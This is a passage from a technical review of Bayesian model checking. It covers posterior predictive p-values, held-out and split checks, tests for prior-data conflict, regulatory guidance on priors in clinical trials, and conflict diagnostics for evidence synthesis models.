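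The partial p-value can also have no connection to the fit. In the model of twenty binary outcomes, the total number of ones contains all the information about $\theta$, so removing it leaves only the uniform prior, and the partial p-value is the same as the one from Box's check of the prior. Under that prior, every total from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so the p-value for seven or more ones is 0.67.

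Robins and colleagues also suggest changing the discrepancy so that $r$ becomes zero. The simplest version subtracts the fitted prediction, giving $T(y)-\nu(\hat\theta)$, but the analyst must then re-estimate $\theta$ for every replicated dataset. A second version subtracts the part of the discrepancy that changes with the parameters. This avoids refitting but requires derivatives that can be hard to obtain in a complex model. It also lets an analyst who has a particular alternative in mind build the most powerful large-sample check against small departures toward that alternative.

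### Recalibrating by simulation

Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk keep the ordinary p-value and work out how surprising it is. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Fit the model to the simulated dataset and compute its posterior predictive p-value.
3. Repeat many times, and report the proportion of simulated p-values at or below the observed one.

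The result is uniform under the prior predictive distribution by construction. But a thousand simulated datasets require a thousand extra model fits, and the prior must be one from which it is possible to draw. Robins and colleagues describe a variant that simulates from the fitted model instead. If $r$ is known, their formula does the job without any simulation:

$$p_{\text{adj}}=1-\Phi\!\left(z_{1-p}\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)$$

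where $z_{1-p}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. For the number of switches in the twenty outcomes, $r$ is about 0.28. The formula turns 0.029 into 0.006, much closer to the exact 0.002 even though the sample is small.

Published results appear to disagree on whether recalibration also restores power. Robins and colleagues find that it gives the same large-sample power as the partial p-value. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, argue that it need not help at all. Their example fits a normal model with a free mean to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the sample mean does not converge to a fixed value. With the mean as the discrepancy, the posterior predictive p-value stays at 0.5. The recalibrated p-values are uniform whether the data are normal or Cauchy, so they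 cannot detect the misspecification.

The two results are compatible. When $r$ is below 1, the p-value still varies with the misfit, and recalibration expands that variation to its proper scale. In the Cauchy example $r$ is 1, so the only variation left to expand is the random error of the simulation.

### Checking on data left out of the fit

Held-out checks avoid the problem more directly. The analyst fits the model to one part of the data, simulates replications of the other part and compares them with the held-out observations. In the derivation above, the error in the fitted prediction is now independent of the error in the new discrepancy, so their variances add and the gap has the same standard deviation as the reference distribution. Moran and colleagues prove that the p-value is uniform in large samples for any approximately normal discrepancy that meets standard conditions.

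In their simulated regression with 50 observations and 100 coefficients, a prior that was too loose let the model overfit. The held-out check rejected the model, but the posterior predictive check and both kinds of recalibration did not. In another experiment, they fitted a linear factor model to data with a nonlinear structure. The posterior predictive check rejected the model in 12.6 per cent of the simulations and the held-out check in 63.2 per cent. When the data were linear, the held-out p-values were not quite uniform, but they did not cluster around 0.5.

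They also fitted models of up to 1,000 topics to *New York Times* articles, using half of each article to infer its topics and the other half for the check. Beyond 200 topics, the model started to memorise the text and the held-out check began to reject it. The ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 throughout.

Holding data out leaves less data for both fitting and testing the model, and a different split can give a different p-value. Holding data out also rules out discrepancies that must be computed from all the observations together. The guarantee covers a single planned test, so testing repeatedly as data accumulate requires other methods.

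Held-out checks can be weak too. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, arrived independently at the same procedure, which they call a single split check, and worked out its power. If the model can match the average value of the discrepancy but not its spread, the power of a two-sided 5 per cent check converges to

$$2\,\Phi(-1.96/\rho)$$

where $\rho$ compares the real sampling variation with the variation that the model predicts. More data do not raise this limit. If the real variation is smaller than predicted, the power is even below 5 per cent.

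Their solution, the divided split check, cuts the data into many folds, runs a single split check in each and tests whether the resulting p-values are uniform. A persistent departure from uniformity becomes easier to detect as the number of folds grows. For $N$ observations they recommend about $N^{0.49}$ folds for well-behaved models, since many more would leave the folds too small for the p-values to be calibrated.

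One experiment used a Poisson model for counts whose variance was about 200 times their mean, with the mean as the discrepancy. The posterior predictive check had almost no power. The single split check detected the fault about 90 per cent of the time however large the sample was, while the power of the divided check approached 100 per cent. All three kept false alarms at or below about 5 per cent when the counts were Poisson. All three had nearly full power when the discrepancy was the average squared count, which the Poisson model could not match.

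Li and Huggins found a similar result with real data. They fitted a one-parameter model to delays of flights from New York in 2013 and checked a statistic that is almost the same as the fitted parameter. On samples of up to 5,000 flights, the posterior predictive check never detected the misfit, and the single split check detected it about half the time. As the sample grew, the divided check soon detected it nearly every time.

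The posterior predictive check had more power than any of the split checks in a hierarchical model whose variance for individual observations was too small. The divided check also detected no problem with the normal model of Newcomb's 66 measurements, because each fold contained too few observations. Strong priors cause false alarms in the split checks. Li and Huggins advise against the single check if the prior carries a tenth or more of the combined weight of prior and fitting data, and against the divided check if it carries a hundredth or more.

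The choice of data split should depend on how the model will be used. A richer model of the flight delays had a posterior predictive p-value of 0.132. A single split that mixed earlier and later flights gave 0.626, but fitting to the first half of the period and checking on the second gave a value below 0.001. That model was therefore unsafe for forecasting, even if it described the existing data well.

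### Gelman's reply

Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, rejects the premise that a p-value ought to be uniform. He calls a quantity with a uniform distribution a u-value and treats the posterior predictive p-value as a probability statement about future data. A value of 0.4 means that, if the model is right, there is a 40 per cent chance that the discrepancy in replicated data will exceed the discrepancy in the observed data. This probability is as well calibrated as the model's other probabilities. He compares the difference between p-values and u-values to that between Bayesian posterior intervals and classical confidence intervals, which also answer different questions.

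He also rejects power as a goal. He expects enough data to refute any of his models, so rejection teaches him little. If a false model predicts some feature well, a check of that feature should not indicate a misfit.

Gelman's first example has one observation $y$ from a normal distribution with unknown mean $\theta$ and standard deviation 1. The prior for $\theta$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. Suppose $y=500$, five prior standard deviations from zero. The posterior predictive p-value is 0.486, while recalibration against the prior gives $3\times10^{-7}$. Gelman prefers the posterior predictive p-value. The posterior is centred at 499.95 with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1, and it would hardly change if the prior standard deviation were anywhere from 50 to 5,000. The recalibrated value would change enormously over that range, even though the choice of prior standard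 deviation has no practical effect on the inference.

In Gelman's second example, by contrast, an analyst wants to test the skewness of 1,000 observations, of which 990 are missing. If the analyst fills the gaps with draws from the fitted model and checks the completed dataset, the p-value will be near 0.5 even if the ten real observations are plainly skewed. Gelman agrees that the raw p-value is useless here and that a recalibrated one would work. He advises against discrepancies that depend heavily on values imputed from the model, but sees no general reason to worry about p-values that are not uniform.

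Gelman and Greenland (2014) argued the matter by email in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist, replied that the complaint is about how often the check detects errors, which does not depend on whether the p-value is a valid posterior probability. He read the first example in the opposite way, arguing that an observation of 500 under that prior suggests a serious problem, perhaps a miscoded value or even fraud, and that the posterior is fine only if the data and the likelihood are sound. He proposed always reporting a prior or recalibrated check next to the posterior one.

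Gelman agreed that looking at several kinds of replication is a good idea but would not make it a rule, because the right kind depends on what the analyst wants to predict. He also disputed the phrase "using the data twice", arguing that the p-value is conditional on the data and so uses them once. Greenland pointed out that $y$ appears on both sides of the conditioning bar, once to build the reference distribution and once to locate the observed value within it. These are two descriptions of the same calculation, so choosing between them does not change the false alarm rate.

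### When 0.5 is not reassuring

Gelman's interpretation of the p-value is correct, but a true statement about future data can still be poor evidence for the model. If two datasets of equal size come from the same process, each is equally likely to have the larger mean. So a probability of about 0.5 that the next mean will be larger is right, on average, for almost any process. It is as accurate for the Cauchy data as it would be for normal data.

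In the Poisson example from Stan's guide, the check on the mean gives a p-value of 0.49, so by Gelman's standard the model fits this feature. But the model's nominal 95 per cent interval for the mean has a real coverage of only about 58 per cent, and an analyst who took 0.49 as support for the model's inferences about the mean would trust that interval.

A held-out check on the same mean can detect this excess variance. The counts have a variance of about 30 where the model predicts 5, so $\rho$ is $\sqrt{6}$, and Li and Huggins's formula gives a power of 42 per cent in large samples. The same proportion of intervals miss the true mean, since both results come from the model understating the variance.

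Gelman's defence therefore works for an analyst who needs only the feature being checked and already knows that the model was free to match it, but not for a reader who concludes from a list of unremarkable p-values that the model has passed a series of tests. Berkhof and colleagues, including Gelman, acknowledge that the conservative check may lack sensitivity. An extreme p-value is easier to interpret, because in large samples the check's conservatism makes the p-value understate the evidence of misfit.

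An analyst can judge how strongly a passed check supports a model by simulating data that depart from the model in a way that would matter, refitting the model to those data and counting how often the check detects the departure. It is worth testing held-out checks this way too. Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2022), in *The Posterior Predictive Null*, simulated data with three distinct clusters and fitted models with one to four. All of the models passed a held-out check based on the likelihood, since a model with too few clusters could widen them to cover the data. Flexible neural networks, by contrast, can match so many features of their training data that $r$ is close to 1 for most checks on those data.

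## Prior-data conflict

A prior-data conflict arises when the data favour parameter values to which the prior gave very little probability. This can happen even when the likelihood is correct, whereas a wrong likelihood makes the data surprising at every parameter value. Evans and Moshonov (2006) argue in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* for testing the prior and the likelihood separately, because more data can outweigh a badly placed prior, as in the earlier coin example, but cannot correct a wrong likelihood.

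### An observation of 500

A posterior predictive check can completely miss a prior-data conflict. In Gelman's example, the prior for the unknown mean is centred at 0 with standard deviation 100, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the observation is 500. The observation lies five standard deviations from the centre of the prior predictive distribution, giving a two-sided prior predictive p-value of 0.0000006, but the posterior predictive p-value is 0.49.

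The gap between the two results follows a simple rule in normal models. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the prior, $s^2$ the sampling variance of the observed mean, and $z$ the distance between the observed mean and the prior mean, in prior predictive standard deviations. The posterior predictive check of the mean replaces $z$ with

$$z\,\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{1+r}},\qquad r=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

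where $r$ is the weight that the posterior mean gives to the data. This is the same shrinkage factor that makes posterior predictive checks conservative in large samples. Here $r$ is 0.9999, and a distance of 5 shrinks to 0.035.

### The test of Evans and Moshonov

Evans and Moshonov check for prior-data conflict by asking how unusual the whole likelihood function is among those that would arise if the parameter came from the prior. They reject the simpler check of whether the best-fitting parameter value lies in the tails of the prior. When the data are imprecise, that value can lie far out while the likelihood is still high across the values that the prior favours.

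A sufficient statistic makes this practical. A summary $T(y)$ of the data is sufficient if it determines the likelihood up to a constant factor. It is minimal sufficient if one can also compute it from any other sufficient statistic, so that it carries no excess detail. For coin tosses it is the number of heads, and for normal data with a known variance it is the sample mean. If $m$ is the prior predictive density of $T$, the p-value is

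$$p=\Pr\big(m(T(y^{\text{rep}}))\le m(T(y))\big)$$

with $y^{\text{rep}}$ drawn from the prior predictive distribution. This is Box's check restricted to a minimal sufficient statistic. For $n$ normal observations with variance $\sigma^2$ and mean $\bar y$, and a normal prior with mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\tau^2$, it becomes

$$p=2\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\bar y-\mu_0|}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}}\right)\right)$$

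Evans and Moshonov also consider ten binary outcomes with a Beta(5, 20) prior on the probability of success. This prior has mean 0.2 and puts nearly all its weight below 0.5. Nine successes are very improbable under it, and only ten successes are less probable, so the p-value is the prior predictive probability of nine or ten successes, which is 0.000117. A single success gives a p-value of 0.74.

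### Why the likelihood comes first

The restriction to $T$ rests on a factorisation of the joint distribution:

$$p(y,\theta)=p(y\mid T)\;p(T)\;p(\theta\mid T)$$

The first factor describes the details of the data that $T$ leaves out. It depends on neither $\theta$ nor the prior, so an analyst can use it to test the likelihood alone. The second factor is the prior predictive distribution of $T$, which the analyst can use to check the prior. The third factor is the posterior.

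For example, in the sequence of twenty binary outcomes with only three switches, the minimal sufficient statistic is the total number of ones. The uniform prior makes every total equally likely, so the p-value for prior-data conflict is 1. The exact test of the switches, which gave 0.002, uses only the first factor, the distribution of the data given that total. The fault therefore lies in the independence assumption, not the prior.

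The likelihood should be tested before the prior because it gives meaning to the parameters that the prior describes. If no parameter value describes the data well, there is no correct region in which to concentrate the prior. Englert, Evans and colleagues (2018), in *Checking the Model and the Prior for the Constrained Multinomial*, add that when a joint check fails, the analyst cannot tell whether the likelihood or the prior is at fault.

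A minimal sufficient statistic can still contain information unrelated to the prior, such as the value of an ancillary statistic, which has the same distribution for every $\theta$. Evans and Moshonov consider a measurement made with one of two instruments, chosen at random with known probabilities. The minimal sufficient statistic consists of the reading and the identity of the instrument, and the identity is ancillary. Suppose the common instrument has noise variance 1, the rare one has noise variance 3 and a 1 per cent chance of selection, and the prior variance is 1. If the rare instrument is chosen and its reading equals the prior mean, the unconditional p-value is about 0.012, because that instrument was unlikely to be chosen. Evans and Moshonov therefore compare the reading only with those expected from the instrument used, which gives a p-value of 1 here.

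Similar conditioning can show which part of a prior is at fault. In another of their examples, 20 observations come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, but the prior places the mean near 50. The check of the prior for the variance uses the sample variance and gives a p-value of 0.48. The check of the prior for the mean, conditional on the sample variance, puts the sample mean almost 32 units into the tail of a distribution with a typical spread of about one unit. Without the conditioning, the p-value for the sample mean is 0.002, which is much weaker evidence of conflict. Some models don't allow this decomposition, because it requires a statistic whose distribution depends on only one part of the parameter.

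### When a conflict does little harm

A prior can conflict with the data and still have little effect on the estimate. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and 20 observations with variance 1 have a sample mean of 3. The prior predictive standard deviation of the sample mean is $\sqrt{1+1/20}$, or about 1.02, so the sample mean is 2.93 standard deviations from the prior mean and the two-sided p-value is 0.003. The posterior mean is $20\times3/21=2.86$, so the prior moves the estimate by 0.14, which is less than one posterior standard deviation (0.22).

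The next table compares this case with the observation of 500 and with a single observation of 10 under the same standard normal prior and noise variance of 1. The posterior predictive p-values are one-sided.

| Data | Prior sd | Prior predictive p-value | Posterior predictive p-value | Posterior mean | Shift from the data, in posterior sds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One observation of 500 | 100 | 0.0000006 | 0.49 | 499.95 | 0.05 |
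| Twenty observations with mean 3 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 2.86 | 0.65 |
| One observation of 10 | 1 | about $10^{-12}$ | 0.00002 | 5 | 7 |

All three cases involve a prior-data conflict, but the posterior predictive check detects only the last, in which the prior pulls the estimate far from the data. An analyst who cares only about the estimate may not mind missing the other two conflicts, unless the improbable value is itself an error, a possibility Greenland warned about.

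To decide whether to ignore a conflict, Evans and Moshonov compare the inference with the one from a noninformative prior, such as a flat prior. The analyst chooses the smallest difference that would matter in practice and ignores the conflict if the difference is below it. With a limit of 0.2, the analyst would ignore the conflict in the second row. With a limit of 0.05, the analyst would need about 60 observations to ignore it, assuming that the sample mean stayed at 3. For the Bernoulli model, Evans and Moshonov also give an upper bound on the difference between the two posterior modes, so the analyst can choose a sufficient sample size before seeing any data.

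### What more data do to the test

Most tests of a false hypothesis give p-values that shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but the p-value for prior-data conflict does not. In the normal model, the term $\sigma^2/n$ vanishes and the p-value converges to the prior probability of a value at least as far from the prior mean as the true mean is. If the true mean is 3 and the prior is standard normal, the limit is 0.0027, slightly below the 0.003 from 20 observations. The posterior mean still converges to 3, so the conflict stops affecting the estimate even though it remains.

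In general, under regularity conditions, the p-value converges to

$$\Pr\big(p(\theta)\le p(\theta_{\text{true}})\big)$$

where $\theta$ comes from the prior and $p(\theta)$ is the prior density. This is the prior probability of all the values that the prior considered no more plausible than the truth. Englert and colleagues proved the result for counts in any number of categories, for bounded prior densities that are continuous almost everywhere and have no flat stretches.

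They applied the test to 363 observations from a study of fly diversity, sorted into 18 categories from the most to the least common. One prior, built on the judgement that every category's probability almost certainly lay between 1/450 and 1/2, gave a p-value of 0.36. A second, with an upper limit of 0.2, gave a p-value of zero, within the accuracy of the simulation. The largest category held 40 per cent of the observations, so the limit of 0.2 was plainly too low.

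The limit also caps the test's power, because all the observations in a dataset share a single value of $\theta$, and one draw gives limited information about the distribution it came from. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences*, derive the power for a normal prior with the wrong mean. Suppose the analyst's prior is standard normal, but $\theta$ really comes from a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. By their formula, a 5 per cent test has a power of 56 per cent with one observation of noise variance 1. Power rises to 82 per cent with ten observations, and to only 85 per cent with an unlimited number.

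### Measuring how far the posterior moved

A technical weakness of the Evans and Moshonov test is that its p-value depends on the choice of minimal sufficient statistic. A sample mean and its cube carry the same information, so either can serve, but switching from one to the other changes the density $m$ and hence the p-value. Nott and colleagues note that an extreme enough transformation can produce any answer.

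Their alternative measures how far the data moved the analyst's beliefs. It uses the Rényi divergence from prior to posterior,

$$R_\alpha(y)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\int\left(\frac{p(\theta\mid y)}{p(\theta)}\right)^{\alpha-1}p(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta$$

The analyst chooses the order $\alpha>0$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 this becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it becomes the largest value of the log ratio of posterior to prior. A large divergence alone does not indicate a conflict, because precise data always move a vague prior a long way. The p-value therefore compares it with the divergences expected under the prior predictive distribution:

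$$p_\alpha=\Pr\big(R_\alpha(y^{\text{rep}})\ge R_\alpha(y)\big)$$

The divergence depends on the data only through the posterior, so the analyst does not have to identify a sufficient statistic, and the result does not depend on the scale.

In the normal model with known variance, the divergence grows with the squared distance from the prior mean, so the two tests give identical p-values for every $\alpha$. They differ for a coin with a uniform prior on the probability of heads. The Evans and Moshonov p-value is always 1, since every number of heads is equally likely, but the divergence test can indicate a conflict when nearly all tosses land the same way. After 100 heads in 100 tosses, the version with unlimited $\alpha$ gives a p-value of $2/101$, or about 0.02.

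The large-sample limits explain the disagreement. In the limit, the divergence test uses the prior density divided by the Jeffreys prior, rather than the density itself. The Jeffreys prior is a default prior that gives more weight to regions where the data can distinguish neighbouring parameter values more sharply, which for a coin are near 0 and 1. A uniform prior gives these regions less weight than the Jeffreys prior does, so the limiting p-value for a coin with a 2 per cent chance of heads is 0.04. Whether that counts as a conflict depends on whether the analyst meant the uniform prior as a real judgement or as an expression of ignorance.

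This generality requires more computation, because every simulated dataset needs its own posterior. Nott and colleagues reduce the computation with variational approximations, which replace the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. They tried this on stomach cancer deaths in the 20 largest cities in Missouri. As they moved the center of the prior for the typical death rate (on the log-odds scale) away from the data, from −7.1 to −7.4 and then −7.7, the p-value fell from 0.58 to 0.25 and then 0.03.

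### Expanding the prior in a chosen direction

Neither test lets the analyst say which sort of conflict would matter most. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, make this possible by embedding the prior in a larger family $p(\theta\mid\gamma)$, in which some value $\gamma_0$ gives back the original. The test statistic is the score, the rate at which the log probability of the data changes as $\gamma$ moves away from $\gamma_0$:

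$$S(y)=\frac{d}{d\gamma}\log p(y\mid\gamma)\Big|_{\gamma=\gamma_0}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d}{d\gamma}\log p(\theta\mid\gamma)\Big|_{\gamma=\gamma_0}\;\Big|\;y\right]$$

The second form holds under regularity conditions and needs only draws from the ordinary posterior. A large score means a small change to the prior in this direction would make the data much more probable. The p-value is again the prior predictive probability of a score at least as large as the observed one.

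Some families of priors reproduce the Evans and Moshonov test or the divergence test. Increasing the variance of a normal prior gives the same p-value as both tests. For a coin with a beta prior, blending the prior with a uniform one gives the Evans and Moshonov test in large samples, and blending it with the Jeffreys prior gives the divergence test.

The main benefit of building the test on an expansion of the prior is power against a particular kind of conflict. One experiment used a prior for three category probabilities, centred on one third each, and expanded it in two ways. The first expansion thickened the prior's tails, and the second shifted weight towards the first category. The test built on the first expansion had more power when the simulated data came from a prior with thicker tails, and the test built on the second had more power when the data came from a shifted prior.

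The method also applies to the LASSO, a regression technique that shrinks weak coefficients to zero and corresponds to a sharply peaked prior on each coefficient. An expansion that varied the shape of this prior could outperform an existing test based on kurtosis when there were fewer coefficients than observations, but it did worse when coefficients outnumbered observations.

A physics example shows how hard it can be to separate the prior from the likelihood. A photon experiment with three detectors gave counts in the ratio 180:31:30. The prior was flat over the probabilities that quantum theory allows for a symmetric apparatus, and the expansion varied the asymmetry. The p-value was 0.00004, but it rose to 0.56 when the prior used the apparatus's real asymmetry. In a symmetric apparatus, the squares of the three probabilities add up to at most 0.5, but the squares of the observed proportions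 add up to 0.59. The prior therefore gave zero weight to the observed proportions, and no amount of data could have corrected it. Englert and colleagues treat constraints of this kind as part of the model and check them before the prior.

### A conflict between two models

Gelman (2025), in *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data model*, objects to the term "prior-data conflict". He argues that data alone cannot contradict a prior, because they provide information about the parameter only through assumptions about how they arose. The prior also rests on a model, which connects past information to the present question.

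His example is the "Mississippi miracle", a striking rise in fourth-grade reading scores after the state changed its education policy. Many earlier apparent successes in education turned out to be artefacts of selection or data manipulation. That history conflicts with the scores only if one assumes that Mississippi's policy is typical of past interventions and that the scores are unbiased measurements of a series that would otherwise have stayed roughly stable. Either assumption could be wrong. The scores could be biased, for instance, if the state held weak pupils back before the fourth-grade test.

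Gelman illustrates the general point with the observation of 10 under a standard normal prior. The posterior, centred at 5 with standard deviation 0.7, gives almost no probability to the values that either the prior or the data supports. One repair is to give the prior, the noise or both heavier tails, but the result depends on which is changed. The posterior peaks near 9.8, close to the data, with a Cauchy prior, and near 0.2 with Cauchy noise and the original prior.

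Evans and Moshonov explicitly assume a correct likelihood when they check the prior, so the objection does not undermine the tests, but it does limit what one can conclude from a small p-value. A likelihood may pass its own checks and still be wrong in a way they cannot detect. For example, if a bias shifts every measurement by the same amount, the result looks exactly like a misplaced prior.

The right response therefore depends on the cause. In the expansion paper, Nott and colleagues imagine a prior based on an earlier experiment whose results turn out to have been misreported. Correcting the prior is then uncontroversial, even though the new data prompted the correction. When no such explanation turns up, they point to Evans and Gun Ho Jang's proposal to prepare a series of progressively weaker priors before seeing the data, then move along it until the conflict disappears. Some Bayesians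 object that a prior that honestly states someone's beliefs needs no check. Evans and Moshonov answer that a conflict need not force anyone to abandon the prior, but that other users of the analysis would want to know about it.

### Clinical trials

Medical researchers often use priors based on expert opinion or earlier trials, which lets them enrol fewer patients but can bias the result if the new patients differ. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. As Penn (2026) summarises it in *bayprior*, companies should justify the prior, quantify its influence and study how the design performs under other priors and under prior-data conflict, typically by simulation. The guidance does not prescribe particular diagnostics. Penn also cites a 2018 European Medicines Agency paper on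 paediatric medicines, which requires companies to compare the information in the prior with that in the new data and examine the rate of false positive findings.

Penn's software package, also called bayprior, helps analysts build a prior, test it for conflict and write a report for regulators. By default it approximates both the prior and the likelihood with normal distributions. If these have means $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_\ell$ and standard deviations $\sigma_\pi$ and $\sigma_\ell$, the basic quantity is

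$$z=\frac{\mu_\ell-\mu_\pi}{\sqrt{\sigma_\pi^2+\sigma_\ell^2}}$$

The package converts $z$ into a two-sided p-value and also reports $-\log_2 p$, in bits. It adds a "surprise index" and two measures of overlap between the prior and likelihood. Penn cautions that all five depend on the same distance between the means of the prior and likelihood, relative to their spreads, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. Penn's formula for the surprise index divides the distance by $\sigma_\pi$ alone, but the index values in the worked examples equal $z$.

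The main example is an invented cancer trial in which 18 of 40 patients (45 per cent) respond to treatment. A prior combining two experts' opinions has mean 0.36 and standard deviation 0.109, and gives a p-value of 0.50. A deliberately sceptical prior centred on a response rate of 20 per cent gives a p-value of 0.026, which the package labels a mild conflict. Penn regards this conflict as the expected result of a stress test, not a fault in the trial.

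The test's failure to detect a conflict is only weak evidence for the experts' prior. With the package's default approximation and a 5 per cent threshold, the test would report a conflict in a trial of 40 patients only if at most 4 or at least 25 responded. It would usually miss a true response rate of 50 per cent, although that is well above the experts' average guess.

Penn has not yet measured how often the diagnostics raise false alarms and leaves this to a companion paper. For some common combinations of prior and data, users can replace the normal approximation with the exact prior predictive distribution. The package also offers a prior that mixes the experts' opinion with a vague distribution, weighted 80 to 20 by default in the examples. If the data fall far from the experts' prediction, Bayes' rule shifts weight to the vague part, which limits the harm from a conflict whether or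 not a test detects it.

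## Conflict between sources of evidence in one model

Two sources can contradict each other just as a prior can contradict the data. Suppose one study estimates a quantity at 0 and another at 6, each with a standard error of 1, and a model with a flat prior treats both as unbiased measurements of that quantity. The posterior has mean 3 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71, so its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4 and excludes both estimates. The standard deviation would also be 0.71 if both studies had reported 3, because it depends only on their standard errors. The difference between the estimates has a standard error of $\sqrt2$, so the estimates are 4.2 standard errors apart. Two sound studies of the same quantity would differ by at least this much in about one pair in 45,000.

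A posterior predictive check of the first study understates the conflict because that study has already pulled the fit halfway towards its own result. Under the fitted model, a repeat of the study has mean 3 and standard deviation 1.22, so the observed 0 is only 2.4 standard deviations away (p = 0.014). When the first study is predicted from the second alone, the difference is 4.2 standard deviations.

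A disagreement between two numbers on the same scale is visible without a model. But large evidence syntheses combine surveys, registries and trials that often measure different quantities linked by formulas, so the analyst has to construct the comparison.

### Splitting a node

A graphical model represents a model's assumptions as a network. Each node stands for an unknown quantity or a set of data, and arrows run from each node to the nodes that depend directly on it, without forming a loop. To split a node $\theta$, the analyst replaces it with two copies, $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, and divides the surrounding evidence so that no information passes between them. Each copy then has its own posterior for what should be the same quantity.

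The statisticians Marshall and Spiegelhalter proposed this in 2007 for the group-level parameters of hierarchical models. With $\delta=\theta_a-\theta_b$, their two-sided conflict p-value is

$$c=2\min\big\{\Pr(\delta\le0\mid y),\;\Pr(\delta>0\mid y)\big\}$$

In practice, one draws from both posteriors and counts how often the first draw exceeds the second. A small $c$ means the two sides disagree. In the two-study example, $\delta$ has mean −6 and variance 2, so $c$ is 0.00002. Because each side uses different data, the check avoids the conservatism of posterior predictive p-values, and $c$ is uniform when both posteriors are normal and the two sides agree.

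Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2013), in *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis*, extended the method to any node in the graph. If splitting a node leaves one copy without a prior, they give it a default one, usually the Jeffreys prior. For a quantity with only a few possible values, they report the probability that the two copies are equal, which has to be interpreted differently from the measure for other quantities. For example, if a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity comes back positive for a disease with prevalence $\pi$, this probability is $0.1+0.8\pi$, which never falls below 0.1 however rare the disease is.

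One of their applications estimates HIV prevalence among women attending prenatal clinics, using twelve data sources. In one source, 12 of 882 women had injected drugs in the previous five years. In another, 10 of 473 such women had HIV. In a third, 74 of 136,139 women born outside sub-Saharan Africa had HIV. The first two figures don't look odd separately, but the three together imply that women who inject drugs account for about 59 per cent of the infections among women born outside the region. The model also assumes that every infected woman who injects drugs carries a variant of the virus called serotype B, so at least that share of the infected women born outside the region should carry it, but only 5 of 31 did.

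Presanis and colleagues compared the direct evidence on each quantity with the indirect evidence from all the other sources. They found that the first two studies, on the number of women who inject drugs and on HIV among them, conflicted with the rest of the model.

Sources of evidence can conflict even when the model fits every dataset. In a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic in England, Presanis and colleagues compared blood-test surveys with official estimates of the number of people with symptoms. The full model fitted the data, but only with an implausibly low estimate of the proportion of infections that cause symptoms. Splitting the node for the number of symptomatic people gave conflict p-values below 0.1 in the children's age groups. Among adults, the blood-test estimates were so uncertain that the split found no conflict, which is weak evidence of agreement.

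### Groups in a hierarchical model

In a hierarchical model, each group is a source of evidence about the others. Observations vary around their group's mean $\theta_i$ at the lower level, and the group means vary around an overall mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$ at the upper level. *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (Bayarri and Castellanos, 2007) examines which checks can detect a fault in the upper level.

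In one simulated example, five groups of eight observations had means of 1.56, 0.64, 1.98, 0.01 and 6.96. The last group came from a different distribution, but under the model all five came from the same normal distribution. With the largest group mean as the discrepancy, the posterior predictive p-value was 0.41, because the posterior for the last group's mean parameter $\theta_i$ is concentrated near 6.96 and replicated data for that group therefore resemble the observed data. The partial posterior predictive p-value, which removes the discrepancy's contribution to the fit, was 0.01.

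The difference persisted across repeated simulations in which ten group means came from a log-normal distribution. The partial check at the 5 per cent level detected the fault 42 per cent of the time, while the posterior predictive check almost never did. The posterior predictive check remained conservative even with 200 groups, as its p-values still clustered around 0.5 when the model was correct.

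Bayarri and Castellanos found the same pattern in records of heart surgery on children under one year old at 12 English hospitals. For the highest death rate, the posterior predictive p-value was 0.23 and the partial posterior predictive p-value was below 0.005. Node splitting, which compares each hospital with the other eleven, also gave a p-value below 0.005 for the Bristol Royal Infirmary and at least 0.17 for every other hospital.

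*Comment* (2008), a reply to the paper, recommends the mixed predictive replication described earlier, which here means drawing new group means from the fitted model. This method is less conservative than the ordinary check, but Presanis and colleagues note that it is still somewhat conservative unless the analyst also leaves out the group being tested.

In *Comment*, Evans (2007) extends the factorisation he developed with Moshonov to the upper level. If the groups are equally large and have the same known variance, the sum of the group means and the sum of their squares contain all the information about $\mu$ and $\tau$. Under the model, all sets of group means with the same two sums are equally likely, so the largest mean has an exact reference distribution, given those sums, that does not depend on any prior for $\mu$ and $\tau$. For the five groups above, this gives a p-value of 0.024.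 Evans would check the lower level first, then the upper level, and the prior for $\mu$ and $\tau$ last.

He objects that the partial posterior check depends on which default prior the analyst chooses. In *Rejoinder*, Bayarri and Castellanos (2007) find his approach too limited because in many models the statistics it requires do not exist or are hard to identify.

### Score discrepancies

Node splitting shows that two sides disagree, but it treats every kind of disagreement alike. Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025), in *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, combine it with the score test for prior-data conflict, in which the analyst expands the prior in a chosen direction. Let $\theta_1$ be the parameters that link the source under test to the rest of the model, and $\theta_2$ the parameters specific to that source. The method has five steps:

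1. Fit the model without the source under test, and draw a value of $\theta_1$ from the posterior.
2. Holding $\theta_1$ at that value, fit the source under test and draw one value of $\theta_2$.
3. Expand the distribution $p(\theta_2\mid\theta_1)$ with a parameter $\alpha$, such as one that changes its variance, and compute the score at the drawn values:
$$S=\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p(\theta_2\mid\theta_1,\alpha)\Big|_{\alpha=\alpha_0}$$
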